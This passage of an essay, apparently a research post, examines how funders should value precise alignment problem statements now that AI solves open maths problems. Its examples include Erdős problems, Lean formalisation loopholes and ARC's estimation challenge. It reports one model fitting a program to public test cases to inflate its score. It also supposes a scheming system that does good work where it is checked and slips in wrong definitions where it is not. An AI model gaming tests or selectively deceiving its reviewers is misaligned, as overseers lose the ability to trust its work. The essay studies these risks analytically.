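AISI has a milder version of this difficulty. Its alignment team wrote lists of open problems, its experts helped applicants shape their proposals, and it led the fund that chose among them. The separate panel keeps sponsors from approving proposals they helped write, but it doesn't help applicants who think AISI's lists leave out the real problem. The coalition also includes OpenAI, which supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, as well as Anthropic and Microsoft. These AI companies know a great deal about the systems, and they have a commercial interest in which dangers researchers study.

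A funder could reduce this difficulty by asking two groups different questions. People who have worked on a problem can best judge whether a proposal repeats a known failure, while people who have the original worry but didn't help formulate the problem are better placed to judge whether a solution would relieve it. The MIRI review came close to this by using both advisers and outsiders, but it mainly asked the outsiders about technical quality.

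### What funders have not published

Funders have written much more about how they intend to choose than about how their choices turned out. Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three of MIRI's papers in 2016, which is unusual. It also said it would probably do a deeper reassessment two years later. That reassessment does not seem to have appeared, and Open Philanthropy relied on its earlier explanations for the 2019 grant.

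Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published scores for its 2025 call, or said how many conceptual proposals it received and how many passed the high bar. AISI has published a list of the projects it funded, but apparently not the scores or its reasons for rejecting the others. No funder seems to have checked, several years after funding a problem formulation, whether it had proved faithful, tractable and important.

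Some of the old judgements are specific enough to review. In 2016 the advisers thought MIRI's agenda would be of little use if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems all rely on deep learning, so that scenario looks much more likely. A reviewer could ask whether anyone has used logical induction to make such a system safer, and whether the money would have achieved more elsewhere. The answers might embarrass MIRI or the funder that increased its support, but they would help people who judge definitions in future.

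The missing records matter most for judging the high bar for funding conceptual research. If funders rarely support this research because it has made little progress, fewer people will work on it and it will probably keep making little progress. An outsider would see the same lack of progress if the research were hopeless. To tell these two cases apart, a funder could back a few well-argued problem statements, record what it expects from each, and publish what happened.

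## What is a precise statement worth when AI can solve well-posed problems?

A funder who pays for a problem statement has usually waited years to learn whether anyone can solve the problem, but in mathematics the wait is now sometimes a few hours.

Some of the first open problems that AI solved in any number came from Paul Erdős. The Hungarian mathematician posed thousands of problems and offered prizes for solutions, from $10 to several thousand dollars. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which lists 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The article says the collection suits AI because most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done best, and because they vary so much in difficulty that even a mediocre model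 could solve a few. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. The same month, an internal OpenAI model disproved a much more important conjecture from 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, another internal model solved ten open problems using about $2,000 of computation in total. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports special cases of 27% of the 372 and full solutions to another 63%, or about 234 problems, which is one full solution for every 17 problems tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result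 took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Pagel recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026).

People had posed these questions long before. OpenAI said a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). So for most of these results, the people running the model contributed little more than the problem.

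### Is posing the question now the slow step?

Suppose a theorist needs two months to turn a worry about AI into a precise question and ten months to answer it. If AI reduces the ten months to a week, the project takes a little over two months, and formulating the question is about 90% of that. Even instant answers would make the project only six times faster. Any further gain must come from formulating questions faster or wasting less time on bad ones.

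In March 2026, Africa argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that alignment research was approaching this point. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all fully specified work, such as running a defined experiment or proving a lemma by a known strategy, within 6 to 12 months. Formulating problems seemed much harder to automate. For example, researchers who study a model's "persona", the character it adopts, must decide whether to define it as a cluster in the model's activations, as a pattern its behaviour keeps returning to, or as something else. A model can propose twenty definitions, but somebody has to judge which captures the original concern. Africa expected AI assistance to roughly double the speed of this work, with no sudden jump within 18 months.

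Africa, a member of AISI's alignment team, said that three of the five agendas under consideration still lacked the right crisp questions. Africa's view is informed, but a team that specialises in choosing research directions has an obvious reason to think that AI will automate its own work last. Africa also described the quantitative evidence about formulation as "thin" and asked readers to suggest benchmarks.

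Nearly nine months later, the forecast about execution looks too cautious for mathematics. Africa thought well-scoped mathematical work might lag behind machine-learning experiments by 6 to 12 months, which would put its near-complete automation between March 2027 and March 2028. The October results came seven months after the forecast, and although the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, these were open research problems, much harder than proving a lemma by a known strategy.

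Nobody can score the forecast about formulation yet, because the 18 months end in September 2027 and there still seems to be no accepted way to measure skill at formulating problems. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, ran into this difficulty in June. Publicly available systems solved seven of its ten problems between them. But in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. They consider these at least as important as proofs.

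Personal accounts provide some evidence. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimated in October that AI had raised their productivity at mathematics by about 50%, because it was good at some steps and still pretty bad at others. If AI did a third of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, productivity would rise by 50% (1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5). This fits Africa's picture, though dynomight was still mostly following an old routine and suspected that a better one existed.

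### Could AI write the statements too?

In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models were not yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because given their speed they would otherwise have produced many more results. Many more results did arrive two months later, but they answered existing questions, so they are only weak evidence about whether models can pose good new ones.

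*A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) assumes that AI will soon be reliably superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. If "all" is right, good formulations will be scarce only briefly. Africa also allows that what people call research taste may turn out to be an ordinary search through possibilities that feels like intuition. A tool that quickly derived testable predictions from a proposed definition would also make bad definitions much easier to reject.

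AI can already help to criticise formulations. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to ARC's conjecture about mechanistic estimators, which saved ARC from relying on a false conjecture. This is probably the clearest case from 2026 of AI settling a precisely stated question that came out of alignment research. But even with a proof of the conjecture, ARC's test would still have been flawed.

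ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge gave models a well-defined target with automatic scoring. One entrant left almost all of the research, ideas and experiments to them. During the warm-up round, the entrant noticed a sudden improvement in the score and asked a second model to investigate. The second model found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test cases. Later Claude Fable, which was directing a group of GPT agents, generated its own test cases. The entrant couldn't tell whether these were for legitimate measurements or for cheating, and banned their use for evaluation.

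For this entry, the models also listed 69 rejected ideas, each with the measurement that ruled it out. Three of the scripts behind these verdicts contained a statistical mistake. The expected squared error of an average of three independent estimates is the squared bias plus a third of the variance, but the scripts reported all of it as squared bias. A method with a variance of 3 and no bias would therefore have appeared to have a squared bias of 1. The mistake reversed at least one verdict.

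The entrant caught the fitted test cases because a sudden jump in the score looked suspicious. A model's draft definition of honesty has no score, so a similar shortcut would be much harder to notice.

### What a checked proof leaves unchecked

When Lean accepts a proof, it establishes that the proof is valid for the statement somebody typed. It doesn't establish that the statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, gives this example:

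For all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement "aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all a, b, c, n in ℕ with n > 2" looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, where ℕ includes zero. Taking a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it. A model asked to prove or refute it could refute it in one line, and Lean would correctly certify the refutation. A careless reader might then announce that AI had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

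Requiring both a and b to be positive repairs the statement. Requiring only a to be positive is not enough, because it still allows 1³ + 0³ = 1³.

Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot this mistake, but most statements are longer. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem at all. For instance, one paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

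A similar distinction applies to the December papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

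Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. A solver could correctly prove a different version and leave the intended question open. DeepMind's agent tried only Erdős problems that someone had already translated into formal logic, so its successes also depended on how good those translations were.

Mathematicians have a safeguard that alignment researchers mostly lack, a library of definitions that experts have checked. One of the October results is a theorem that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the library's definition of the function, which leaves little room to rig the statement. No such library contains an agreed definition of "knows" or "manipulates".

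The other safeguard is that mathematicians often have a good idea of what the answer should be. The company Axiom Math used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians already accepted. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, for example, the statement would have been false and so impossible to prove. But nobody knows in advance whether a particular definition of honesty should be achievable. A proof that some training method achieves it is therefore little evidence that the definition is right, and a surprisingly easy proof may be a reason to suspect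 that the definition is wrong.

### Quick answers to the wrong question

When solving problems was slow, a bad formulation often did little harm because it stayed unsolved for years, which gave critics time to find the fault. A fast solver removes that delay and also tends to select bad formulations.

Suppose researchers publish 20 precise problems about deceptive AI. Sixteen capture the worry behind them, but four accidentally leave out the hard part, which makes them easier. A model solves three of those four and only two of the other sixteen. The flawed problems are then a fifth of those published but three fifths of those solved, and a company arguing that its system is safe will naturally cite the solved ones.

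Bowkis and colleagues describe how such mistakes could end up in a safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Training a model to produce work that people approve of discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Models that share training data are also likely to share blind spots, so approval of a formulation by ten copies of a model is much less reassuring than approval by ten independent experts. As automation advances, AI agents would propose the concepts and measures themselves. Human researchers would then have to judge the results as a funding body judges those of a grant, and funders have found conceptual work especially hard to judge. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment people may discover them only after a company has released a dangerous system.

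Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is the hardest kind to evaluate, but is more hopeful about automating it. People can evaluate the work directly, or evaluate the process that produced it. To evaluate a problem statement directly, they would read it and think about it, perhaps with AI assistance. Carlsmith doubts that such assistance would let average online workers judge new research in string theory, and a formulation of deception might be similarly hard to judge. To evaluate the process, researchers would test an AI system on questions whose answers they can check, and study how its behaviour carries over to questions whose answers they can't.

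Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use the extra labour to improve both kinds of evaluation before relying on AI for conceptual work. This order is sensible but depends heavily on the system not scheming. A scheming system could do excellent work wherever people can check it, then offer a subtly wrong definition where they can't. Even without scheming, skill at proofs may not carry over to choosing what to prove. First Proof's referees often found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest ones. A problem statement with the same fault would define the routine parts precisely and leave the main difficulty vague.

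### What this changes for funders

A contest like the 2022 ELK prize would be much harder to run today. ARC took about three weeks after the deadline to announce its results for 197 proposals. At that pace, 2,000 proposals would take about 30 weeks, and entrants using a good model could easily produce that many. Bloom already sees people post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system wrote and checked and no human has read. A funder who wants informal proposals now needs to set aside much more money for judging, or limit the number of entries.

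For formal problems, the funder can try to solve a draft before paying anyone to promote it. Attempts on 20 drafts would cost $20,000 at $1,000 each, the upper end of the rough estimate by Leech and colleagues. A faithful problem can turn out to be easy, so a quick solution wouldn't automatically count against a draft, but the funder should ask somebody who holds the original worry whether the solution relieves it. If the solution exploits a loophole, as with the zeros in the Fermat example, the author can close the loophole and try again. A failed attempt is less informative, since the model in October failed on most of its problems. The method also helps little with ELK in its original form, because no program can decide whether a model "knows" that its answer is wrong.

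Precision should receive less credit than it used to, because AI can supply much of it. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that anyone assessing a mathematical paper as a human contribution should subtract whatever standard AI tools can reproduce and credit indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it or creating a concept. A funder could apply the same rule to problem statements by giving the applicant's original concern to several models and checking what the applicant's formulation adds to theirs. In some cases, a model would match a month of the applicant's work. The comparison would also provide some of the evidence about AI's skill at formulation that Africa found missing.

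The rule has a weakness if the funder cares more about safety than about who deserves credit, because an AI-written statement that captures a neglected danger is just as useful as one written by a person. Somebody still has to recognise that the statement is good, and that work needs to be paid for whether or not the author needs to be paid.

Bloom's website shows how valuable such work can be. Much of the recent progress on Erdős's problems depended on somebody choosing sensible versions and recording which were still open, although Erdős's prizes rewarded people who solved them. At Christmas 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that a model had solved Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. A list of alignment problems needs similar maintenance, and each problem also needs a note on the worry it came from and what a solution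 would leave out. AISI has made a start with its lists for specialists.

Africa advises grantmakers to stop paying for fully specified technical work, fund open-ended technical research and formulation, and invest heavily in senior researchers with good judgement. This follows if formulation stays difficult for AI. But if Litt's premise holds and AI soon becomes superhuman at posing problems too, a five-year grant made for this reason would continue after the shortage of good formulation had ended. Grants of about a year, renewed after again comparing the researchers' work with what models can do, would be safer under either forecast.

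The funder should also keep some money for understanding and explaining solutions once they are found. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find new uses for the ideas in OpenAI's October papers if and when they understand them, and wants to keep human understanding central to the field. In alignment, the people who must decide whether to release a system may receive a solution as thousands of lines of code about an estimator or a game. Somebody has to explain to them which danger the solution removes, and the person who turned the original worry into a problem is often well placed to do that.
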